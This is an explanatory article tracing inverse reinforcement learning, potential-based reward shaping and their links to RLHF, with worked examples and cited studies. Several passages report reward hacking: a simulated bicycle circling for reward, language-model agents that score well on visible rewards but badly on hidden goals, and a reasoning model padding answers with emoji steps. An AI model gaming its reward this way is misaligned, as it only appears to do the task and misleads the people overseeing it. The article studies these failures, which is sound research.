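# Inverse reinforcement learning, apprenticeship learning, preference-based reinforcement learning and reward shaping before deep learning, and what they became

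## Reward functions, and two readings of the early work

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action. For example, someone who wants a robot to collect empty cans can give it one point per can and leave the rest to the learning algorithm. A person has to supply the rule for assigning points, called the reward function, and for many tasks that rule is surprisingly hard to write.

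Between 1998 and 2012, a fairly small number of researchers tried to get around this difficulty. In a three-page conference piece, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, Russell (1998) raised the problem of inferring the reward behind an agent's behaviour. Others had agents learn from demonstrations, from a trainer's ratings, or from comparisons between two attempts at a task. Still others studied when a designer can add rewards without changing which behaviour is best. Several of these ideas reappear in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, and especially in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains neural networks on human judgments. The early work came first, but it is not obvious whether it made the later work possible.

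### Goals as numbers

All of this research uses one mathematical model, the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action, a discount factor and a reward function. For a car on a motorway, the state might record the lane and the distance to the nearest vehicle, and the actions might be "move to the left lane" or "stay". "Markov" means that each state must contain everything about the past that affects the future.

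A policy is the agent's rule for acting. For every state it gives the probability of choosing each action. The agent's aim is to find a policy that earns a high return, meaning the total of all future rewards, with later rewards usually counting for less. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the standard textbook, write the return from the start as

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

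where R₁ is the first reward, R₂ the second, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. An exercise in their chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives the rewards −1, 2, 6, 3 and 2, with γ = 0.5. The return is then −1 + 1 + 1.5 + 0.375 + 0.125 = 2. With γ = 0.9 the same five rewards come to about 9.2, because the large reward in third place keeps most of its worth. A low discount factor makes for a short-sighted agent, so the choice of γ is already part of the choice of goal.

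The value of a state under a policy is the agent's expected return if it starts there and follows that policy. Values satisfy the Bellman equation: the value of a state equals the expected next reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. Most reinforcement learning algorithms estimate values and use them to improve the policy. The reward function and the rest of the MDP determine the best achievable value of every state, and finding a policy that achieves these values is a computational problem.

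That leaves the reward function itself. A table with a separate number for every state is hopeless for anything but a toy, so the early researchers usually built rewards from features, which are measured properties of a state. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used fifteen features in a driving simulator. Five recorded which lane the car was in, counting the ground off each side of the road as a lane, and ten recorded the distance to the closest car in the same lane. The reward is a weighted sum,

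R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s),

in which each φ (phi) is a feature of the state s and each w is a weight, positive for things the driver likes and negative for things the driver wants to avoid. This reduces the whole goal to a short list of weights. It also means that anything missing from the features counts for exactly nothing. A reward built from lanes and distances is indifferent to a passenger's comfort.

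### Why the reward is hard to write

Abbeel and Ng used driving as an example of a task whose reward function is hard to write. A driver keeps a safe following distance, stays away from kerbs and further away from pedestrians, holds a reasonable speed, perhaps prefers the middle lane, and avoids changing lanes too often. Writing the reward function means giving each of these an exact weight. Abbeel and Ng reported that they could drive competently but did not believe they could confidently specify a reward for "driving well". They added in a footnote that the true reward is often easy to name in English. For driving it might be "our personal happiness", but that does not help someone who has to compute the reward from the positions of cars. In practice, they wrote, engineers adjusted the reward by hand until the behaviour looked right. Their work with robots and conversations with people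 in industry had persuaded them that this was a serious barrier to using reinforcement learning more widely.

Errors in a reward function matter because the agent optimises whatever function it has. Sutton and Barto warn against giving a chess program points for capturing pieces, since it might find a way to capture pieces and still lose the game. They advise rewarding the outcome and leaving the method to the agent. But a reward that arrives only at the end of a long task gives the agent little information to learn from, so designers are often tempted to reward intermediate steps too.

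Better practice and stronger algorithms had not eliminated this problem by 2021. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined 19 publications that applied reinforcement learning to self-driving cars, ten of them in detail. For nine of those ten, they could calculate the total reward for two simple cases: a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway, and a car that never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the higher total to the drive that ended in a crash.

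Knox and colleagues then asked how much risk each function would accept. They looked for the probability of success p at which the reward function is indifferent between staying parked and setting out:

G(parked) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash).

They used p to calculate how many kilometres a car must average per collision for driving to score higher than staying put. Even under the strictest of the nine functions, driving scores higher for a car that crashes about 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. One of the nine came from a racing video game, for which the comparison is unfair. Knox and colleagues accept that a heavy crash penalty teaches a beginner to stay parked for ever, but they point out that a designer can begin with a better policy, or start with a small penalty and raise it as the driving improves. All eight author teams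 that described their design process had used trial and error, much as Abbeel and Ng had described it 17 years earlier.

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) found the same weakness in a task much simpler than driving. The task takes place on a grid of sixteen squares, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and its score is the number of time steps, out of 200, on which it is not hungry. A reward function for this task needs four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Of 30 expert practitioners, 53% wrote reward functions whose best policy was not the one they intended. The experts tended to choose each number by judging how good that situation was, but the algorithm adds the numbers up over time. If the agent gets enough points for not being thirsty, its best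 policy is to stay by the water and drink.

The problem that the early researchers worked on persists in language models. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes text versions of small grid worlds, each with a reward that the agent can see and a hidden score for what the designer wanted. Leading models, with no special training on these tasks, earned high visible rewards in several of the worlds but did badly on the hidden score. Further reinforcement learning did not correct this in models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, because the models were competent enough to settle early on a rewarding strategy and never came across the safe one. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Abbeel and colleagues, 2017) offers one response, which is to treat the written reward as evidence about the goal rather than as the goal itself, and to allow that this evidence may mislead in situations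 the designer never considered.

### What deep learning changed

Deep learning trains neural networks with many layers, each of which turns its input into something more useful for the next. With the methods above, people had to choose the features, such as a driving agent's lane and its distance to the next car. A deep network can start from raw data, such as the pixels of an image or the words of a text, and learn in training which properties matter. Abbeel and Ng ended their paper by naming automatic feature construction as an important open problem, along with rewards more complicated than a weighted sum, and deep networks supply both.

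The usual date for the change is 2012, the year of AlexNet, a network for recognising photographs built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto. Hsu (2025), in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, a short history from the Computer History Museum, traces neural networks to the late 1950s. Backpropagation, the procedure for training several layers at once, became widely known in 1986, and later work in Toronto showed that networks could read handwritten digits well. One of the papers that Abbeel and Ng cite on learning by imitation describes ALVINN, a vehicle steered by a neural network in 1989. But neural networks could not consistently beat other methods. In Hsu's account, they lacked very large collections of data and cheap parallel computation. AlexNet had both, using the ImageNet collection of labelled images and two graphics cards in Krizhevsky's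 bedroom.

The boundary is therefore one of scale, and it is blurred. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, estimated the computation used to train more than a hundred well-known systems. It doubled roughly every 20 months before 2010 and roughly every 6 months afterwards. They found no sudden jump, and their results hardly changed when they dated the new era from 2012 instead of 2010. Their trend line is at around 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations at the end of the old era, and the largest models of 2022 used more than 10²³. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, credit deep learning with letting existing reinforcement learning methods take in more data and handle high-dimensional environments.

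### Two readings

According to the ideas-first view, researchers can work out alignment ideas before capable systems exist, and only the implementation has to wait. One good reason to take this seriously is that the definition of an MDP doesn't depend on the size of the computer, so a theorem about all MDPs holds for a huge one as well as for a grid of sixteen squares. If the view is right, the early papers should contain today's methods in recognisable form. Later papers should draw on that work and keep its reasoning while using bigger networks and more data. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lends this some support by describing many current techniques as "deeply related" to the early literature on learning from preferences. The view would also imply that it is sensible to develop theory now about systems nobody can yet build.

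The inertness view holds that the early ideas did little until deep learning made them work, so progress in alignment depends on progress in capabilities. Its supporters can point out that Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), the founding technical paper on inferring rewards, demonstrated its methods only on simple problems. If the view is right, the early successes should be confined to toy problems or depend on features that experts chose carefully. The version of an idea that finally works should differ from the original in important ways, and the hardest difficulties should appear only in large models. Supporters can cite Lambert too, since he also stresses how recently anyone formalised the procedures of RLHF. People would then learn to align powerful systems mostly by working on systems that are nearly as powerful, which is nearly the opposite of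 the other reading's lesson.

These views conflict less often than they seem to, because both sides can cite an idea that was complete but went unused for fifteen years. Backpropagation for neural networks, for example, was ready long before 2012, which looks like an idea that needed better hardware, yet it won few contests for most of that time. The two sides disagree about whether having an idea early made the later work faster or better than it would otherwise have been. Nobody can rerun the history to find out, so the evidence has to come from the details of each case.

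### Four questions for each case

Comparing the old formula with the one in use now shows whether the idea was already complete in its present form. Small differences can matter a great deal, because an early method may contain the central equation but lack the part that keeps a large network from going wrong.

One way to judge the early work is to ask whether it was useful before deep learning. A robot that performs a task engineers had failed to program by hand is much stronger evidence of this than a grid-world result, which shows only that a method runs. A few such robots would count against the view that the early work was inert, even if the method never spread.

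The ideas-first view fits well where slow computers or scarce data held an idea back. It fits badly where a concept was missing, because then the idea was unfinished, not just unimplemented. Features are hard to classify, since learning them took both new hardware and decades of research on neural networks. An idea may also have been held back only by a lack of demand, if the systems of the day were too weak for anyone to need it.

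Another question is which parts of present practice descend from the early work and which only resemble it. Citations, shared authors and formulas carried over intact are evidence of descent, but two groups facing the same problem can also reach the same answer independently. Lambert and colleagues observe that writing on RLHF says little about inverse reinforcement learning, although inferring a reward from behaviour is very close to fitting a reward model, the function that RLHF trains on human judgments and then uses as its reward. They attribute this mainly to the engineering route by which a stable form of RLHF emerged. Of the four questions, this one bears most directly on the dispute, because an early idea that later researchers had to rediscover saved them no time.

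## Changing a reward without changing the best behaviour: reward shaping, 1999

Reward shaping means adding rewards for intermediate steps in a task. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* (2023) trace the idea to the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who in the 1930s built up complex behaviour in animals by first guiding them through simple actions. A learning program may collect the extra rewards and never do the task. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) gave a formula for extra rewards that cannot change which behaviour is best, and researchers who train language models still use it.

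### A bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, and earned rewards during the roughly half of each lap when it was heading towards the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm did eventually get the bicycle to its goal. Slides from a course at Brown University (2024) give a similar example, in which a robot footballer gets a small reward for reaching the ball and so may earn more by touching it repeatedly than by scoring.

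The example below shows what goes wrong, using the rewards from Klassen (2016), *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides on the theorem. Each step carries a penalty of 1 point, each step in the right direction earns a bonus of 3, and reaching the goal earns 100. Suppose three states, A, B and C, form a loop, the way out to the goal is from C, and rewards are not discounted. The table compares the plain bonus with a second scheme, in which A, B and C have potentials of 0, 3 and 6 and each move earns the potential of the new state minus that of the old one.

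| Move | Cost of the step | Plain bonus | Change in potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | −1 | +3 | +3 |
| B to C | −1 | +3 | +3 |
| C back to A | −1 | 0 | −6 |
| Whole lap | −3 | +6 | 0 |

With the plain bonus, a lap earns 3 points overall. After 34 laps the agent has more than the 100 points it would get for arriving, and it can keep going forever. With potentials, the move back to A subtracts exactly what the two forward moves added. A lap then loses 3 points, as it did without a bonus, so the agent does better by leaving the loop.

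### The theorem and its proof

Ng, Harada and Russell turned this bookkeeping into a general rule. The designer chooses any function Φ that gives each state a number, its potential. (The capital Φ has nothing to do with the features φ of the previous section.) A move from state s to state s′ by action a then earns, on top of the ordinary reward R, an extra

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The theorem is that R + F and R have the same optimal policies, for any MDP and any potential.

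The proof uses Q-values. The optimal Q-value of an action in a state, Q\*(s, a), is the expected return from taking that action and behaving optimally afterwards. Q-values satisfy their own form of the Bellman equation,

Q\*(s, a) = E[ R + γ max Q\*(s′, a′) ],

where E is the average over possible next states and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. Now subtract Φ(s) from both sides, and both add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the brackets:

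Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max( Q\*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′) ) ].

The two terms after R are the shaping reward F, so Q\* − Φ satisfies the Bellman equation of the shaped problem. With a discount factor below 1, that equation has only one solution, so Q\* − Φ gives the optimal Q-values of the shaped problem. Shaping therefore subtracts the same amount, Φ(s), from the optimal Q-value of every action in a given state, and the action that was best before is still best.

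The same algebra shows that shaping lowers the value of any fixed policy by Φ(s) in each state s. Klassen notes that shaping therefore also preserves near-optimal policies. A policy that is 2 points short of the best under the original reward is still 2 points short under the shaped reward. Undiscounted problems also require that every policy eventually reaches an end state, a condition omitted from the three-state loop example for simplicity.

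Ng and colleagues also proved that the form is necessary, though in a limited sense. If a bonus does not have this form, then from some state there are two routes to the end of the task with different total discounted bonuses. (If every route from a state gave the same total, the negative of that total would serve as the state's potential, and the bonus would have the right form.) One can then construct a task in which the route with the smaller total is better by only half the difference between the totals. The difference in bonuses outweighs this advantage, so the agent takes the worse route.

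So every other kind of bonus misleads the agent in some task, but it may be harmless in a particular one. A designer who knows how the environment works can sometimes use such a bonus safely. The original proof also places a strong condition on the possible transitions between states. Jenner and colleagues relaxed this condition in 2022, according to *Reward Shaping*.

### Two grid worlds

Any potential leaves the best behaviour unchanged, but only a good one speeds up learning. Ng and colleagues suggested using an estimate of each state's optimal value as the potential. If the potential equals that value, every state in the shaped problem has an optimal value of zero, and the agent can recognise a bad action from its next reward. Nobody knows the optimal values in advance, but a rough guess may be good enough.

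Their first test was a square grid with the start and the goal in opposite corners. Each step gave a reward of −1. A move went in the chosen direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise, so an agent heading for the goal got about 0.8 squares closer per step. They therefore estimated the number of steps left as the distance to the goal, counted along rows and columns, divided by 0.8, and used the negative of that estimate as the potential. With this shaping, a step aimed at the goal earns −1 + 0.8 × 1.25 = 0 on average away from the edges, and a step aimed away from the goal earns −1 − 0.8 × 1.25 = −2. Without shaping, both earn −1, and the agent learns which was better only after it has reached the goal and updated its estimates for the earlier squares.

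The second grid had four numbered flags as subgoals, which the agent had to collect in order before going to the goal. The potential was −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5, where n is the number of flags collected so far and t is an estimate of the steps needed to reach the goal. Each flag raises the potential by a fifth of t. Ng and colleagues also tried half of the first potential and a more carefully tuned version of the second. They plotted the learning curve for each potential against the curve for learning without shaping, and reported "substantial reductions in learning time".

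Conditions in the first grid were close to ideal. As Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) point out in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, it had no walls, so the distance along rows and columns was also the length of the shortest path. Both grids were toy problems whose answers a person could guess almost exactly.

### An older result and a simpler method

The central equation predates 1999. Porteus (1975), in *Bounds and Transformations for Discounted Finite Markov Decision Chains*, studied ways to convert a decision process with known transition probabilities into an equivalent one whose best policy might be easier to calculate. *Reward Shaping* credits Porteus with a result similar to the shaping theorem. Ng and colleagues re-established that result and added the argument for necessity. Porteus worked in operations research, whereas Ng and colleagues were concerned with agents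 that learn by trial and error, and used the equation to explain failures like the circling bicycle. This history fits poorly with the ideas-first view, because something close to the theorem had been in print for 23 years when the bicycle rode in circles, although in another field's journal and for another purpose.

A few years later, Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that many learners could do without the shaping rewards altogether. The proof concerns Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of estimated Q-values and corrects one entry after every step:

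Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α( r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ).

Here r is the reward just received and α sets the size of the correction. Suppose one learner starts with a table of zeros and receives shaping rewards, while another receives none but starts each table entry at the potential of its state. After a first step from s to s′, the shaped learner's correction is α(r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)), because its table entries are still zero. The other learner's correction is the same, but its γΦ(s′) and Φ(s) come from the table. Wiewiora proved by induction that the corrections stay equal as long as the two learners have the same experiences. Their tables therefore always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. The usual rules for choosing an action depend only on the differences between Q-values, so the two learners also behave identically.

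For problems with a finite list of states, Wiewiora advised simply using the potential as the starting values in the table. The equivalence also means that a badly chosen potential can slow learning enormously, even though it leaves the optimal policy unchanged. In tasks where the agent has to find a goal, starting values that are too low can make the search take a time exponential in the number of states and actions.

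For problems like the 1999 grids, then, shaping did nothing that a better initial table of Q-values could not do. A neural network has no such table, and Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, describe adjusting a network's initial Q-values as challenging and undesirable. Wiewiora had already suggested that shaping might still be useful where states vary continuously. This gives some support to the inertness view, since shaping became hard to replace only when learners stopped using tables.

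### What the guarantee is worth in deep reinforcement learning

A theorem about optimal policies does not establish how a neural network behaves while learning one. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that such results establish that shaping is safe for the task, but not whether it helps.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested both in 160 training runs. Their agent had to reach a goal on a nine-by-nine grid by passing through a single gap in either a wall or a line of lava, and it could see only a small patch of the grid around it. They trained it with PPO, a standard algorithm for neural-network policies. In 20 of the runs, the agent got a bonus whenever it moved closer to the goal and no penalty for moving away, the same scheme that sent the bicycle round in circles. None of these agents learned the task. They went round in loops, and Khabibullaev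 and Dandekar calculated that stepping back and forth between two neighbouring squares for ever is worth about as much as reaching the goal. When they put the same distances into the potential-based formula, agents with the same field of view learned about as well as they did with no shaping.

The straight-line distance made a poor potential because it drew the agent towards the obstacle rather than the gap. A potential based on the shortest path around the obstacle sped up learning on the lava grid, but computing that path requires a map. With the same potential on the grid with a wall, when the agent saw only a five-by-five area, three of ten runs got stuck in loops and never learned. All ten runs without shaping learned. The cause of the failures is still unknown.

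The lava exposed a more dangerous gap in the guarantee. In tasks that end, every end state must have zero potential. Otherwise the agent keeps some of the potential when it stops, and the total depends on where it stopped. But if the potential is minus the distance to the goal, every other state has a negative potential, so stepping into any end state earns a bonus, even if it is lava. Halfway to the goal, with the straight-line potential, dying earns an immediate shaping reward of about 0.5, while the best step forward earns about 0.12. Over a whole episode, the shaping rewards add up to the same discounted total whether the agent dies or reaches the goal, so dying is never the optimal policy. An agent early in training has not yet learned this and may step into the lava, which would matter much more for a real robot than the optimal policy. With the wider view, 53% of episodes in the first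 500,000 steps ended in lava under the straight-line potential, compared with 23% without shaping.

Even a perfect potential does not guarantee faster learning. Müller and Kudenko used the true optimal values as the potential for a table-based learner on a 25-by-25 grid. The learner learned quickly when all its Q-values started at zero, but had not converged after 100,000 steps when they started at 1 or at −1. With high starting values, the agent has to try every action before it can recognise the good one. With low ones, it tends to stick with the first poor action it tries. They propose adding a constant to the potential, which compensates for the starting values without changing them. *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough* (2026) also used the optimal values as the potential, for neural networks trained with PPO on a simulated trading game with a known exact solution. Shaping improved the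 result in three of five paired runs, but the average gain in payoff was 1.57, with a 95% interval from −5.00 to 8.14, which is not good evidence that shaping helped.

The discount factor in the formula can also make the shaping reward negative when the agent improves. With γ = 0.99 and a potential of 10, this happens for any improvement of less than about 0.1, because discounting takes away more than the improvement adds. Jeon, Heim and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, found that discounting made training unstable when they taught a simulated humanoid robot to run. They set γ to 1 in the shaping term and left it at 0.99 elsewhere, knowing that this gave up strict invariance. Potential-based shaping then converged only slightly faster than ordinary bonuses for posture, height and symmetrical legs, but it needed much less tuning because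 the engineers could change the size of the shaping rewards without harming the result.

### Rewards for each step of a language model's work

A language model working through a mathematics problem has the same difficulty as the learner on the bicycle. It can earn a reward for a correct answer, but only after many steps of reasoning. A process reward model is a network that scores each step, and the obvious plan is to add its scores to the final reward.

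Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, tried this on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model learned to pad its solutions with steps of a single word or an emoji, because most steps earned a positive score whether or not they contributed anything. Before this training, it answered 25% of problems correctly on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. Rewarding only correct answers raised that to 31%. With the step scores added, accuracy was 11% after one pass through the training data and fell further later. *Stop Summation* (2025) describes related failures. In one run with doubled step rewards, reward and accuracy fell sharply at training step 365. In another, which normalised the scores differently, the model learned to write its entire solution as one step.

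Gao and colleagues' main remedy, which they call Delta, rewards each step with the difference between its own score and the next one. The scores in the middle cancel, so padding no longer raises the total. In effect this is the 1999 formula with γ = 1 and the negative of the score as the potential, but their reference list does not include Ng, Harada and Russell, and they seem to have arrived at it independently. The total still contains the score of the first reasoning step, which the model writes, so it can still gain reward by opening with a step that scores well. A further term for the move from the question to the first step would have cancelled this score too. Accuracy recovered to 30.7%, or to 31.4% when Delta was combined with a cap on the scores. The step rewards no longer did harm, but on this model they added less than one percentage point to the accuracy achieved with the final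 reward alone.

Rewards that cancel in this way can also come from temporal-difference learning, the family of methods that includes Q-learning and corrects estimates by comparing the values of successive states. *TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to train agents that answer hard questions by searching. Each time the agent runs a search or opens a page, a frozen copy of the original model estimates how probable the correct answer is, given everything found so far. The basic reward for that step is the change in a value calculated from this probability. Closing half of the remaining gap earns log 2, or about 0.69, and a redundant search earns nothing, so the agent cannot raise its total by searching more. On BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of difficult searches, training raised the score of a model with 4 billion parameters from 7.2 to 35.6. That gain reflects all of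 the training, including the reward for correct final answers, so only part of it is due to the step rewards. The reward used in training also spreads credit over several steps, because a search may prove useful only when the agent opens one of the results, so the rewards no longer cancel exactly.

The condition on end states is easy to overlook here. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) invokes the theorem for a reward based on the quality of a model's reasoning. The potential of a partial chain of reasoning is its score from a reward model, so the differences add up to the score of the complete response. But a complete response is an end state, so its potential should be zero. Two correct responses with different scores get different totals, so the theorem alone cannot guarantee that the best policy is unchanged. The one-step rewards in *TRACE* also leave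 a remainder, which depends on how probable the correct answer is at the end of the search.

Some recent papers are more careful about what they take from the 1999 theorem. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) treats the formula as a guide to what makes a good reward for each step of a proof, and claims no formal guarantee. *Length Value Model* (2026) recommends keeping the potential fixed during training, because the original theorem does not directly cover one that changes along with the policy. A later extension allows the potential to change, provided that what the agent gains on entering a state still cancels when it leaves. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this extension, and uses a model that understands images to supply a potential that improves during training. The formula is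 the same as in 1999, when people had to guess the potential. Deep learning has changed the method most by letting a network estimate it from pictures or text.

### A faithful copy of the wrong goal

The theorem guarantees that shaping preserves the best policy under the reward R that the designer wrote, whether or not R reflects what the designer wanted, so no choice of Φ can repair a mistake in R. Most of the driving rewards that Knox and colleagues examined scored a crash above staying parked. If the difference is 5 points, it stays at 5 after potential-based shaping, which lowers the value of both policies by the same amount, the potential of the starting state. A well-chosen potential might only help the agent learn the bad policy sooner.

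The formula lets a designer keep the goal separate from hints about how to reach it. If the goal is simple to state, such as "reach this square", the designer can put all the hints into the potential, where a mistake may waste training time but does not change the best policy. This improves on the bicycle's reward, which mixed the goal with the hints. The formula does not help with driving well, because nobody can write down that goal.

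One alternative is to work out the reward from the behaviour of someone who already drives well. The theorem is an obstacle to this, because R and R + F lead to the same best behaviour, so we cannot tell them apart however long we watch an ideal driver. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse and colleagues, 2022) describes this ambiguity in full.

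## Inferring a goal from behaviour: inverse reinforcement learning, 1998 to 2000

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) takes a record of behaviour and infers a reward function that could have produced that behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, presented the first algorithms under that name in 2000. Alignment researchers later hoped to use IRL to teach machines human values. Control engineers had already run into the problem's main difficulty in the 1960s, before it was called IRL.

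### Autopilots, car owners and bees

The control theorist Rudolf Kalman posed an early version of this problem in 1964. Engineers normally choose a performance index, which is a formula for scoring the result, and then calculate the best control law, which is a rule that turns measurements into commands, as an autopilot does. Kalman started with the control law and looked for every performance index that would make it the best one.

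Obermayer and Muckler (1965), in *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, a report for NASA, applied the idea to people. They assumed that a human operator is optimising something and tried to calculate what it was. Engineers then often chose a performance index by trial and error, as later ones did with reward functions. Obermayer and Muckler's results were inconclusive, though some trends in the data were consistent with operators optimising.

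They also warned that a suitable scoring formula can make any control system optimal, even an unstable one. To exclude such trivial answers, they adopted Kalman's restrictions, which include a linear system, a single control variable and a quadratic index, such as a weighted sum of squared errors. Kreindler and Jameson (1972) loosened these restrictions by allowing the index to include products of the system's state and the control signal. They found that every linear system whose feedback depends only on its current state is then optimal for some index, so we learn nothing about such a system from knowing that it is optimal in this sense.

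Since the 1980s, economists have also fitted MDPs to people's choices over time to recover their preferences. They use these models to predict how people would respond to policies that no government has tried. One model estimated the preferences of Danish car owners under very high taxes on new cars, and predicted that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol would leave most citizens better off, raise revenue and cut emissions. Rawat and Rust (2026), who survey this work in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, conclude that it and inverse reinforcement learning had independent origins and ended up with similar mathematics.

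Russell had a scientific motive for raising the problem in machine learning in 1998. He suggested that IRL could provide models of human and animal behaviour, which are difficult to specify by hand, according to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Slides from McGill University (2024) give foraging bees and singing birds as examples. A biologist may know that a bee cares about food, effort and danger but not how it weighs them. The abstract of the 2000 paper also gives a practical motive, acquiring skilled behaviour from an expert.

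Inverse reinforcement learning was proposed as a tool for biology and robotics, and AI safety was not among these motives. The idea came early, as the ideas-first view holds, but another 16 years passed before Russell and others built a formal account of alignment on it.

Ng and Russell wanted to infer the reward function instead of just copying the expert because they considered it the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". For example, a braking rule copied from a driver may fail on an icy road, even though the driver's goal hasn't changed.

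### The condition a reward must meet

Suppose we know an expert's whole policy and all the transition probabilities, but not the reward. Label the actions so that the expert's choice in every state is action 1. Write the unknown rewards as a column of numbers R, one for each state, and let P₁ be the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under action 1. The Bellman equation for the expert's values V is then

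V = R + γP₁V, so V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R.

Here I is the identity matrix, and the inverse simply adds up all future rewards with their discounts.

The expert's policy is optimal if no other action ever leads to something better. The reward depends only on the current state, so it is the same whichever action the expert takes, and only the value of the next state matters. For every state and every other action a, with its own table Pₐ, we need P₁V ≥ PₐV. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives this step from the Bellman equation. Substituting for V gives Ng and Russell's condition:

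(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a.

A reward explains the behaviour if and only if it meets the condition. Unfortunately, R = 0 always meets it, because both sides are then zero and every policy is optimal, including the expert's. Any positive multiple of a solution is also a solution, and so is the sum of any two solutions.

A world with two states, A and B, shows how little the condition can restrict the reward. In each state the agent can stay or move to the other. The expert moves to B and stays there. With γ = 0.9, the value of B is 10 times its reward, and the value of A is its own reward plus 9 times B's. The value of B minus the value of A is R(B) − R(A), so the condition reduces to R(B) ≥ R(A). All the rewards in this table meet it.

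| Reward for (A, B) | Value of A | Value of B | Gain from moving to B instead of staying in A for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| (0, 100) | 900 | 1,000 | 900 |
| (5, 5) | 50 | 50 | 0 |

In the world where we watched the expert, a robot with any of these rewards can act as the expert did, though (5, 5) also permits any other behaviour. Now suppose someone adds a penalty of 50 points for moving between A and B. A robot with the reward (0, 100) still crosses, but a robot with (0, 1) or (5, 5) stays where it is. The expert never faced such a penalty, so the record contains no evidence about which robot is right. This weakens the claim that rewards transfer well to new situations, because the true reward does, but not every reward that fits the expert's behaviour does.

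### Choosing one answer

Ng and Russell narrowed the choice with two preferences, which The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains in plain terms. They wanted a reward under which the expert's action is much better than the next best one, and they wanted the rewards to be small and mostly zero. In symbols, they maximised

Σ [ Q(s, 1) − max Q(s, a) ] − λ Σ |R(s)|,

where the sums run over all states, the maximum is over actions other than the expert's, and λ (lambda) sets the strength of the preference for small rewards. The reward also has to meet the optimality condition and stay within a fixed limit, since otherwise multiplying it by a thousand would always improve the score. This is a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves efficiently.

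For the two-state world with a limit of 1, the first sum is 1.8 × (R(B) − R(A)). If λ is below 1.8, the best answer is (−1, 1). If λ is above 1.8, the best answer is (0, 0), the useless solution that the method was supposed to avoid. Even if the expert's reward was (0, 1), the program can return it only when λ is exactly 1.8, where it is one of many tied answers. The result therefore depends on the designer's preferences among rewards as well as the expert's behaviour. Ng and Russell presented their preferences as heuristics, not as a way of finding the expert's true reward.

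Ng and Russell gave two more algorithms. One handles problems with infinitely many states by writing the reward as a weighted sum of features. The other needs only a sample of the expert's behaviour. It starts with a random policy and finds feature weights under which the expert does better than that policy. It then computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the policies the expert must outperform, and repeats. Each round requires solving a complete reinforcement learning problem, so the method takes a lot of computation when the world is large.

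The experiments were small. Shaz-5's GitHub replication, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*, describes two of them. In the first, an agent crosses a grid of 25 squares between opposite corners, with a 30% chance of moving in a random direction at each step. Only the goal square carries a reward. The replication recovered a reward close to the true one from a trained agent's policy. The second is the "mountain car", a standard exercise in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. In both cases the researchers knew the true reward and could check their answer against it, which nobody can do when inferring a person's goals.

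These are toy problems, as the inertness view predicts. Ng and Russell listed how to handle experts who do not act optimally as an important problem for later work, and it turned out to be much harder than choosing between (0, 1) and (0, 100).

### A game between a person and a robot

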